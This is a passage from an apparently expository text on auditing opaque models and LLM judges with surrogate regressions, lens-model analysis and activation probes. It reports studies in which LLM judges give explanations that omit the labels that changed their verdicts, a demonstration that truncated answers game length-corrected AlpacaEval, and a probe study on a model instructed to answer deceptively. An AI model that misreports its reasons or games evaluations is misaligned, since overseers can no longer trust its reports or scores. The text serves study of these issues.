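GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions that typically lasted 16 minutes. It could write code that sent invented patients to the model being audited and received predicted log-odds, but it had no access to the model's weights or to any patient data. It had to return a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of medically unexpected relationships, all in a format that a program could check. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first session. After the sessions, they read every tool call and found that Astra had never tried to look inside the tool in these query-only sessions.

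Astra's surrogates reproduced the models' log-odds for the later patients with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a conventional surrogate that Liu and Yang fitted. The conventional surrogate had 42 terms, with curves for the three continuous cues, straight lines for the rest and two interactions. Both did worst on the neural networks, where the mean R² was 0.941 for Astra's surrogates and 0.925 for the conventional one. In extra sessions, Liu and Yang let Astra see the weights of the two clean networks, which made almost no difference (0.951, against 0.947 through queries alone).

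Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 sessions. The three sessions on each model always agreed, so the result is better counted as 23 of 24 models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 80 to 99 percent. The flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversals. It found another reversal, in the effect of being unconscious, even though only 1 percent of patients were affected. An archive would contain few such patients, but an auditor who can query the model can invent as many as she needs.

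A program that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws found all 24. The comparison was uneven because they knew which three kinds of flaw the program should look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, though Astra's prompt also named the three kinds. Nobody knows how well Astra would find a kind of flaw that its prompt didn't mention, which matters more for real audits. The loan auditor, for instance, had no reason to suspect a penalty on one district until she found it.

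Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Liu and Yang had set a check in advance that required an effect of at least 0.25 log-odds on average across patients, and they expected at most 10 percent of reports to fail it. Of the 1,089 checkable reports, 60 percent failed. Most of these described a real but small effect in the model, usually a step of about 0.15 in a model built from decision trees, whose predictions always change in steps. Others described effects that held only for some patients. The remaining 164 reports, 15 percent of those checkable, described things that Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all. They made this breakdown after seeing the results, and it counts an effect as present however small it is.

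Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful sessions. But it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models, and in those the top item passed the check only six times. A hospital that commissioned such an audit would not know whether its model was clean, so it would have to test even the top item.

The unexpected relationships held less often. Astra extracted 601 of them from the clean models, and 11 percent held in the later patients, compared with 6 percent of random pairs of cues. A conventional statistical scan of the training data produced a shorter list, of which 28 percent held. When Liu and Yang first screened both lists against the training data, the rates were nearly equal, at 33 percent for Astra and 30 percent for the scan. A flexible model learns some noise from its training data, and a faithful surrogate reproduces that noise, so Astra's low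 yield does not indicate poor fidelity. An auditor has to check the relationships against outcome data to learn whether they hold in patients.

### Brevity against faithfulness

Astra's surrogates were more faithful than the analyst's but about three times as long, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42. The extra terms reduced the unexplained variance from 4.1 percent to 2.4 percent. Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not understand a surrogate that long at a glance, and that a shorter one would be less faithful.

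Even a large flaw can be hard to see in a formula of that length. The format that Astra had to use allowed straight lines, bends and products of two cues, but no sudden jumps. To describe a model whose log-odds jump by 1 just above age 68, it would need something like

0.5 × max(age − 68, 0) − 0.5 × max(age − 70, 0)

which climbs by 1 between the ages of 68 and 70 and then stays level. A reader would have to notice that these two terms belong together, among more than a hundred others.

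A short surrogate has the opposite problem, because it can fit very well and still leave a serious flaw in the residual. The analyst's surrogate has the same form as the clean logistic regressions, so it should match them almost perfectly, and its best R² on the eight logistic models was 1.000. Its worst was 0.968, presumably on one of the flawed copies. Anyone who judged the audit by R² alone would have accepted that result. A reversed risk factor might not lower the R², since the surrogate can reproduce it exactly with a weight of the wrong sign. A reader can easily spot that flaw in a list of 42 terms if they know which sign to expect.

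Making a surrogate more complex improves its fidelity more for some scores than for others. Tan and colleagues fitted models of increasing complexity to each score they studied. The table gives each model's squared error as a percentage of the linear model's.

| Score | Linear | Curves | Curves and pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 100 | 63 | 59 | 58 |
| Chicago police | 100 | 98 | 90 | 65 |
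| COMPAS | 100 | 91 | 90 | 92 |

For Lending Club, replacing straight lines with curves removes more than a third of the squared error, and an unreadable random forest removes hardly any more. An auditor can therefore use a readable surrogate there with almost no loss of accuracy. For the Chicago score, an auditor has to choose between readability and accuracy, because the readable models miss much of what the random forest picks up. For COMPAS, giving up readability gains little accuracy, because all four models lack the same questionnaire answers and extra complexity can't make up for them.

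When a longer surrogate fits better, an auditor can still keep the readable one and separately report where it differs from the model. Liu and Yang suggest a process that suits this, in which a language model proposes problems, a program tests each one by querying the audited model, and a person reads only those that pass. In their experiment, this would have reduced the checkable reports a person had to read from 1,089 to 434.

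## Regression models of language model judgments

In Liu and Yang's stroke experiment, a language model did the auditing. Language models also act as judges when they grade other models' answers, screen requests for harmful content and decide cases for organizations. Researchers fit regressions to these judgments either to find out which features a judge favors or to remove the effect of a feature it is already known to favor wrongly, such as length, while keeping the rest of the judgment.

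### Comparing weights

Weller and Barkett wanted to know whether a language model that decides cases for an organization weighs the evidence as the organization does. They fitted ridge logistic regressions with the same cues to the organization's past decisions and to the model's decisions. Then they compared the two sets of weights by their cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ o<sub>j</sub>m<sub>j</sub> / (√Σ o<sub>j</sub>² × √Σ m<sub>j</sub>²)

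Here o<sub>j</sub> is the organization's weight on cue j and m<sub>j</sub> is the model's. The similarity is 1 if the weights are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. If an organization gives two cues weights of 2 and 1, and a model gives them 1 and 2, the similarity is 0.80.

Ten language models decided the 1,000 human rights cases described earlier. The European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in half of them. Similarity to the court's weights ranged from 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini to −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller model from the same company. Six models were above 0.59, and the other four were below 0.09. Neither price nor performance on general benchmarks predicted which models would match the court.

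Weller and Barkett then described the court's weights to each model in words, calling some cues strong indicators and others moderate or weak. GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. Showing the models how their own weights differed from the court's worked less reliably. It helped Claude Haiku 4.5 but lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's similarity, which had been among the highest, by 0.35.

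Across the ten models and three kinds of instructions, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.85. This is expected from the lens model equation, because accuracy here means agreement with the court, and matching is one of the factors that produce agreement.

Cosine similarity resembles the matching term G, which Laubrock's lens analysis of language models computes directly. The two are equal when the cues are standardized and uncorrelated, but they can differ greatly otherwise. In the earlier example of age and credit history, G was 0.95, but the cosine similarity would be 0. Cosine similarity also ignores the regression's constant, so it can be 1 for two models even if one approves nearly everyone and the other rejects nearly everyone.

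The regression fitted to the court's decisions had an AUC of only 0.714, so a weighted sum of the 45 cues captures a modest part of what the court does. Weller and Barkett compared weights but did not audit the residuals. A language model could match the court's weights exactly and still treat applicants from one country worse if no cue recorded the country.

### A predictable judge can be a poor one

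In the second study, five of the models rated applicants in a German credit data set as good or bad risks, using 20 cues. Weller and Barkett evaluated the ratings on 600 applicants, half of them labeled as good risks in the data set.

| Model | AUC of its surrogate | Accuracy | Applicants rated good | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.907 | 53.5% | 9.2% | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.930 | 52.5% | 5.5% | 0.025 |
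| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.939 | 48.8% | 37.5% | −0.043 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.930 | 48.3% | 68.0% | −0.033 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.944 | 44.2% | 50.5% | −0.246 |

The AUC here measures how well the cues predict a model's answers, while accuracy measures how often those answers match the labels. GPT-5.4-nano was the most predictable of the five judges and the least accurate, with fewer than half of its answers correct. The cues did contain useful information, since a regression that predicted the labels from them was right 71.5 percent of the time.

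Models with similar accuracy can have different faults. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved about 33 of the 600 applicants, so its accuracy would have been only 55.5 percent even if all 33 had been good risks. Its actual accuracy implies that about 24 were. GPT-5.4-nano approved about 303 people, of whom only about 134 were good risks. DeepSeek-v3.2 seems mainly to have set its threshold too high, while GPT-5.4-nano weighed the cues badly.

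Weller and Barkett treat the labels as a bank's decisions, and they looked at how heavily the bank and the models relied on protected attributes. They measured reliance as an attribute's share of the normalized weights. The bank's share was 0.16 for personal status and sex and 0.13 for foreign-worker status, while the models averaged 0.08 and 0.11. (If the labels instead record who repaid, the first two figures describe borrowers, not the bank.)

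When Weller and Barkett told the models the bank's weights, the average share for the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The share for foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models and did not rise in any. The models may have resisted using a protected attribute, but Weller and Barkett could not rule out that the models generally have difficulty adopting a policy from a prompt.

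The models also rated how important each cue was in each case. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status highly important in 56.8 percent of cases, although the cue's fitted share was 0.15 at first and 0.03 once the model had the bank's weights. The 0.03 share clearly conflicts with the model's ratings, but the conflict is less clear for the 0.15 share, which is slightly above the bank's own. Standardized weights also depend on how much a cue varies, so a cue that strongly affects a few unusual applicants gets a small weight. The measure itself may therefore account for part of the mismatch.

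### Summarizing a safety filter in rules

Weights are easy to compare when a judge reads coded cues. For judges that read free text, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) propose GloVE, a method that summarizes a judge's policy as a set of checkable rules (*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*). They tried it on two guardrails, which are language models that label requests as harmful or harmless.

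GloVE starts from individual decisions. In one example, a guardrail wrongly labels a cook's question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. Another language model proposes concepts that support each possible label, and LIME finds the words that most influenced the guardrail. A language model verifier then discards any concept that those words do not support. The remaining concepts form a rule that the question is harmful because it involves cutting off heads, despite the culinary context. GloVE then merges similar concepts from many such rules, checking each time that the merged concept follows from the ones it replaces.

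To test fidelity, Gajcin and colleagues applied the rules to seven collections of requests and counted how often the rules and the guardrail agreed. Agreement ranged from 71 to 98 percent for Granite Guardian and from 57 to 97 percent for LlamaGuard. The highest agreement, at least 95 percent, was on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. These are collections of harmful requests, so a single rule that calls everything harmful would match a good guardrail almost perfectly. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, agreement was 74 percent for Granite Guardian and 60 percent for LlamaGuard. Gajcin and colleagues do not mention holding out any requests in the paper's main text, so all these figures may be too high.

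The rules with the lowest fidelity agreed with LlamaGuard on only 57 percent of the OpenAIMod collection, yet they were six percentage points more accurate than LlamaGuard. Rules that disagree with LlamaGuard this often are hardly a model of it, so their higher accuracy only resembles bootstrapping, in which a model of a judge is more accurate than the judge.

Readable rules did not help people much either. Eighteen of the researchers' colleagues tried to predict a guardrail's answers to ten requests. Those given GloVE's rules were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those given rules from an older method based on single words. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

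### Subtracting a known bias

AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, uses a language model to judge a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions against a baseline model's. The chatbot's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. The judge favoured long answers so strongly that the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9 percent when told to be concise and 64.3 percent when told to be detailed.

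To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

log(p/(1 − p)) = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term reflects which chatbots are competing, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large. Setting the length term to zero after fitting the regression gives an estimate of how often the chatbot would win if both answers were equally long. For example, if the model term is 0.20, the length term is 0.46 and the instruction term is zero, the predicted win rate is 66 percent with the length term and 55 percent without it.

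The correction narrowed the baseline model's range to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. Across 38 chatbots, it also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, though this increase was not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

The length correction also created a way to cheat. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut all but the best to a few characters. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7 percent, but the corrected one was 25.9 percent, because the regression attributed the poor results of the cut answers to their length. Adding a penalty on the length weight reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 percent.

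*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a more general regression framework for automated graders. Its regressions can include terms for each grader's severity, each system under evaluation, each question and response length. An interaction term between grader and system shows whether a grader favours models from its own family. The method is Bayesian, so every estimate comes with a range of plausible values.

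This framework can separate bias from noise when graders disagree. In one example, a standard measure of agreement is below zero, which suggests that the graders have little in common. Agreement is much higher once the regression removes each grader's average severity, so the graders had disagreed mainly about how strict to be. The data are simulated, so the example is not evidence about real graders. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short introduction to the framework, recommends checking a grader on the specific task it will be used for.

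Real graders can differ in ways that a severity term doesn't capture. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three language models grade the same machine-learning research proposals. Rescaling the old scores to match the new ones corrected the average, but it accounted for less than 8 percent of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed.

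### When people like length even more

Subtracting a judge's preference for length should bring it closer to human opinion only if people like length less than the judge does. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, tested this with a model called Bridge. It assumes that a hidden score h lies behind people's ratings, and that the language model's ratings come from a second score:

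judge's score = β × h + γ<sub>1</sub>X<sub>1</sub> + … + γ<sub>d</sub>X<sub>d</sub>

The X's are features of the answer, such as its length, and a positive γ means the judge values its feature more than people do. Human ratings of some of the answers make it possible to estimate the γ's.

The γ for length was negative for all six judges on both data sets, meaning that the judges gave length less weight than people did. Even a judge that prefers long answers may prefer them less strongly than people do, and removing its preference then widens the gap. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that length control looked helpful because it was evaluated on rankings of whole systems, while Bridge compares ratings of individual answers. On data from Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave less weight than people did to creativity and engagement, and more to bold text.

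The negative weights may also arise because Bridge's equation has no residual and therefore assumes that h and the listed features fully account for the judge's score. Suppose that longer answers tend to be better and that the judge also makes errors unrelated to any listed feature. Length then helps predict human ratings only because the judge's score is an imperfect guide to quality, and the judge will seem to undervalue length even if it treats length exactly as people do. Maia Polo and colleagues name this kind of misspecification as their main limitation, and they describe their estimates as associations, not causal effects.

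### Is the remainder quality?

Length control subtracts the effect of length from a judge's ratings and treats the remainder as a measure of quality. The loan auditor instead treats whatever her formula leaves unexplained as suspect. Subtraction alone cannot justify either interpretation, because the remainder includes every unmodelled influence. If a judge rewards flattery as well as length, correcting for length leaves the reward for flattery in place.

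Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, tested the effect of subtracting the part of a model's scores that surface features predict. They studied a reward model, a network that scores answers by predicted human preference. For each of 353 programming problems, they prepared a correct and a faulty solution, each with and without added comments, which don't affect how code runs. Running the code established which solutions were correct. They then regressed the scores on the surface features and kept the residuals.

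| Comparison | Correct solution wins, original scores | Correct solution wins, residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain correct against commented faulty | 50.7% | 58.6% |
| Commented correct against plain faulty | 61.5% | 55.0% |
| Average | 56.1% | 56.8% |

Subtraction made the scores depend less on comments, but it hardly improved the reward model's ability to recognize correct code. Correcting for length alone made the scores worse, raising the bonus for long comments on correct code from 0.08 to 0.62. The reward model gave code higher scores for long explanatory comments but lower scores for a single short one, and no single weight on length can describe both effects.

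Weon and Kang made comments equally common on correct and faulty code. In most real data, surface features are related to quality, so subtracting what they predict also removes some of the quality the auditor wants to keep, which is the absorption problem again.

Weon and Kang found this drawback in a test on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. The judge scored how well each sentence answered a question, and the surface features included length and the number of words shared with the question. Subtraction raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.882 on the cases where those features pointed to the wrong label, but lowered it from 0.932 to 0.836 across all cases. Overall agreement with the labels fell in every natural data set where the misleading cases improved.

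In a simulation, subtraction raised the AUC from 0.783 to 0.951 when bias and quality were uncorrelated, but lowered it from 0.933 to 0.737 when their correlation was 0.8. An auditor who has only scores and surface features cannot tell whether the two are correlated.

Surface features may explain less of the variance in newer judges' scores, which would leave less to subtract. On another set of questions, these features explained 31 percent of the variance in an older model's scores but only 3 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5's.

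Trusted outcomes are the best check on the part of a judgment that the regression leaves unexplained. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses a small set of expensive, reliable labels to convert a judge's scores into predicted outcomes. For each system evaluated, it then tests whether the actual outcomes differ from the predictions on average. If they do, the judge overrates or underrates that system, and an evaluator should recalibrate the scores or decline to report them. Opposite errors can cancel in the average, so the paper also suggests checking each tenth of the score range separately.

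### Asking the judge

Asking a language model to explain its verdicts may be a simpler way to learn what it rewards. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether such explanations mention what changed a verdict. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the better of two answers to each of 100 questions and gave a reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the answers, then swapped the labels without changing the answers.

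GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950, and 42 percent of the time when the labels were swapped. Crediting the first answer to an expert and the second to an unknown source, rather than the reverse, raised the first answer's share from 44 to 62 percent. Both judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness in their explanations, and neither ever mentioned a label.

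A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), covered six judges and more kinds of labels, and used pairs of short stories as well as answers to questions. The table gives some of the most revealing results. The shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped.

| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
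|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | New or old | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Answers | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Black or white author | Answers | 0 | 25% |

The explanations were misleading in both directions. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity, which had no clear effect on its choices, and seldom mentioned education when judging stories, where education had a very large effect. With 100 pairs, chance could easily produce a shift of three points, but not one of 74. Because these are net figures, verdicts that changed in opposite directions cancel out, and the labels may have changed more verdicts than the table shows.

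The prompt required the choice before the reason, so the reasons could not have guided the choices. A judge that reasons before choosing might mention the labels more often, and so might newer models. People could also disagree about whether a judge should ignore all these labels, since a date or an author's expertise can be fair evidence about a factual answer. But an auditor who reads only the explanations does not learn that a label mattered, so she cannot object to its influence.

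Explanations can remain sensible after the scores have become uninformative. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2, the new version gave 93 percent of 300 proposals the same score but wrote a different, specific rationale for each. Counting the scores reveals the failure, which someone reading only the rationales would have missed.

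## Probes: what a judge represents and what its answers use

A language model's explanations can leave out whatever changed its verdict, so some researchers measure the network's internal state instead. The loan auditor lacks the access this requires, but anyone can do it with an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that training produced.

### What a probe predicts

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model usually has several dozen layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A list may contain several thousand activations. A token's list can depend on the lists of earlier tokens but not later ones. The model produces its answer from the last token's list in the final layer.

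A linear probe is a regression on these numbers. If h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>n</sub> are the activations at one layer and one token, then

property = w<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>h<sub>n</sub>

For a yes-or-no property, the probe predicts the log-odds that the property holds. The researcher fits the probe on cases for which she already knows the property, and she leaves the network unchanged. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach to 2015 studies that predicted grammatical properties from word vectors. The term "linear classifier probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

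The auditor's surrogate predicts an opaque judge's scores from readable cues, whereas a probe predicts a readable property from the judge's internal activations. A probe's thousands of weights mean little to a reader, so studies usually report only how well it predicts the property. The probe's equation does not include the judge's answer.

Suppose the lender gave the auditor access to its system's activations, and her probe identified applicants' sex from them with 90 percent accuracy, although no form states it. The system might use sex in its scores. But the probe might instead be inferring sex from information about occupation and years of work, which the system processes for other reasons.

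### Whether the probe did the work itself

Even on held-out cases, a probe may succeed because it learned the property itself, not because the network encodes it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed the language model ELMo for the part of speech of each word. They also built a control task in which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe had to memorize them.

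| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

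Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words better than properties of whole sentences, because words recur. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on random tags can come only from the probe. The paper's probe got 74 percent of the random tags right, although other tests had suggested that it was highly selective.

Even a selective probe may recover only what was already plain in the input. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) therefore adds a baseline that predicts the property from the input alone. The loan auditor could fit the same kind of regression to the application forms. If it predicts sex as well as her probe does, the probe provides no evidence about what the system itself computes.

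### Removing what the probe found

None of these checks shows whether the judge uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of use in BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence, by removing the information. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from BERT's activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe did hardly better than guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

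BERT's accuracy before any deletion was 94 percent. These are four of the six properties they tested.

| Property | Probe's accuracy | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
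| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can find where phrases start, but deleting that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Deleting part-of-speech information lowered accuracy far more than deleting random directions did. The last row is hard to interpret because BERT has only 768 dimensions, and deleting almost any 738 of them would ruin its predictions. In these tests, BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting phrase-start information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 percent.

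The method removes information about an attribute only if a linear probe can read it, and it may remove information about other attributes too. If the auditor deleted the directions for sex from the lender's system, she would also delete some information about years of work, which correlates with sex. A change in the scores could come from either loss.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer test on Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, to find the features that a truth probe relied on. Some of these also strongly affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Deleting 16 such features changed 13 percent of the answers. Deleting 16 of the probe's other features changed 6 percent, and deleting 16 random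 features changed 1 percent.

That ranking partly reflects how the features were selected, because the researchers chose the first set for its effect on the answer. Stronger evidence comes from the probe-only features, which shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared ones but changed fewer than half as many answers. On held-out statements, the gap in changed answers was smaller (12.2 versus 8.5 percent).

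### When a probe beats the answer

Probes often outperform the models they examine. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), a classifier trained on activations from the language-model part of Qwen2-Audio, a speech-processing model, identified the level of emphasis on words with 76.5 percent accuracy. When asked directly, the model was 39.2 percent accurate, which was worse than its result without the recording. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports that a probe could locate an artificial disturbance in a model's activations even when the model reported the wrong location.

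In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a simpler explanation than hidden knowledge for most of the gap between the probe's performance and the model's answers in their experiment. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, but the model answered "yes" every time and so scored 50 percent. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

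The model answers "yes" when its score for that word is higher than its score for "no". The difference between the two scores, called the margin, was positive all 1,200 times, so the model always answered "yes". But the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions (AUC 0.887), which means the model ranked the conclusions well and its threshold of zero was too low. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on other problems, and accuracy rose to 81 percent. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

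In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the model, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's. An auditor who can see the probabilities of the possible answers may therefore not need access to the activations.

Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to diagnose poor answers. If the margin ranks cases well, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe ranks them well, the answer does not use some decodable information. If neither does, a linear probe has found nothing for the answer to use. They tried this on descriptions of an ant's moves across a grid, where the model had to check the ant's final position. With four to six moves, the margin and the probe were both near chance (0.54 and 0.58). With two or three moves, the probe did better than the margin (0.70 against 0.59), so some decodable information was missing from the answer.

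Part of the probe's success on the logic problems came from the wording of the conclusions. A probe reached an AUC of 0.817 even with the premises removed. When models wrote their own conclusions, a regression on ten visible features of the text, such as its length, matched or beat the probes. All the tasks were synthetic.

Results from medical images suggest a larger gap. In *MedProb* (2026), probes answered 78.6 percent of questions correctly, while the model's most probable answer was correct for 64.4 percent. But choosing the most probable answer does not correct a misplaced threshold, and Qwen3-0.6B would still have scored 50 percent that way. The probes may also have learned patterns specific to their training data, since those trained on pathology questions failed badly on radiology.

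### Encoding and readout

Laubrock combined probes with the lens model to study six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Laubrock compared each base model, which had learned mainly to predict text, with its post-trained version, an assistant produced by further training.

The study divides the judge's side of Brunswik's lens into *encoding*, where the network turns the cues of a text into activations, and *readout*, where it turns the activations into an answer. Probes test the encoding, so if they succeed but the answers fail, the fault probably lies in the readout.

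Laubrock measures probes and answers on the same scale, d′ ("d prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. Suppose a judge's scores for genuine reviews and for fake reviews each follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread. Then d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the AUC:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

where z(AUC) is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. The √2 is there because the AUC compares two randomly chosen cases, and the difference between two independent scores has √2 times the standard deviation of one.

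| d′ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A negative d′ means the judge tends to rank cases the wrong way round. Laubrock calculates the d′ of the answers from the same kind of margin Villuri and colleagues used, so a misplaced threshold does not affect it.

One task was to recognize fake reviews among 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Another was to decide whether a person or an AI had written a short German chat message. Students wrote 61 of the 300 messages, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rest. The table shows the post-trained models. G, the matching term of the lens model equation, comes from cross-validated regressions on 34 properties of the messages.

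| Model | Reviews: d′ of probe | Reviews: d′ of answers | Chats: d′ of answers | Chats: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.51 | 0.08 | −0.72 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.57 | 0.86 | −0.81 | −0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.59 | 0.50 | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.49 | 0.23 | −0.70 | −0.57 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.79 | 0.17 | +0.28 | +0.37 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.69 | 0.00 | −0.05 | – |

(For Apertus and OLMo 2, G describes the model after the first stage of post-training.)

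Across base and post-trained models, probes separated genuine from fake reviews with a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0 (AUC of at least 0.96), while the models' answers separated them with a d′ of 0.00 to 0.86 (AUC of at most 0.73). A classifier that only counted words reached a d′ of 2.44, so the probes had found only ordinary cues, which the models failed to use in their answers.

Laubrock regressed models' answers on 15 cues to find what they relied on instead. After post-training, these models treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail had almost no correlation with whether a review was genuine (0.03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the most informative cue. Both methods were needed, since the surrogate showed the reliance on detail but only a probe could show that better information was available.

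On the chat messages, four of the five post-trained models with a reported G weighted the cues against their validity. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 and Apertus treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI, but in this collection the students used more long words and adjectives than the AI systems did. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose as formal and elaborate. Many of the cues are correlated, so finding out which cues caused the answers would require editing the messages.

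Laubrock also argues that Villuri's explanation cannot account for these results, because moving a threshold never reverses a ranking. Villuri and colleagues found a similar reversal when they made the 4-billion-parameter model answer with arbitrary letters instead of words. In one version, its margin had an AUC of 0.03, which no threshold could correct.

Post-training tended to worsen judgments of authorship. Over the chats and two other German collections, it lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. But it improved some judgments of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could identify the true statements almost perfectly in every model. Post-training raised the d′ of the Apertus model's answers from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest value the test could register.

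The German texts are private, so nobody else can rerun that part of the study, though the reviews and statements are public. Larger models may also behave differently. In a pilot study with four commercial models, none labelled more than 16 percent of the AI-written chats as AI. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the messages fairly well (AUC between 0.69 and 0.90), so its fault seems to be mainly a misplaced threshold.

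### Swapping layers and activations

Laubrock exchanged parts between versions of the same model to find where post-training had changed the judgments. *Model stitching* joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another. This can work without an adapter because both versions started from the same weights.

On summaries of textbook chapters, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43, and the version after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, had a d′ of −0.04. A hybrid of the base model's first eight layers and the fine-tuned model's other 24 had a d′ of 0.59, and the reverse hybrid had −0.50. The fine-tuned model's early layers were therefore enough to produce the drop in d′, which would be surprising if post-training had changed only the final step before the answer. But both hybrids fell outside the range of the two original models, so combining layers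 from two models also has effects of its own.

*Activation patching* is more selective. The researcher runs both versions on the same prompt and copies one version's activations into the other at chosen tokens and one layer. At layer 16 of 32, copying the activations for the text made almost no difference. Copying those for the question after it raised the fine-tuned model from −0.04 to 0.41 and lowered the base model from 0.43 to −0.42. By that layer, the difference between the versions was in how they processed the question, not in their activations for the text.

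In the lower layers, the encoding had sometimes changed too. In Apertus, the activations for the text carried part of the difference up to layer 12. For negated statements in OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12 produced 82 percent of the improvement. Patching and stitching were inconclusive for the hotel reviews.

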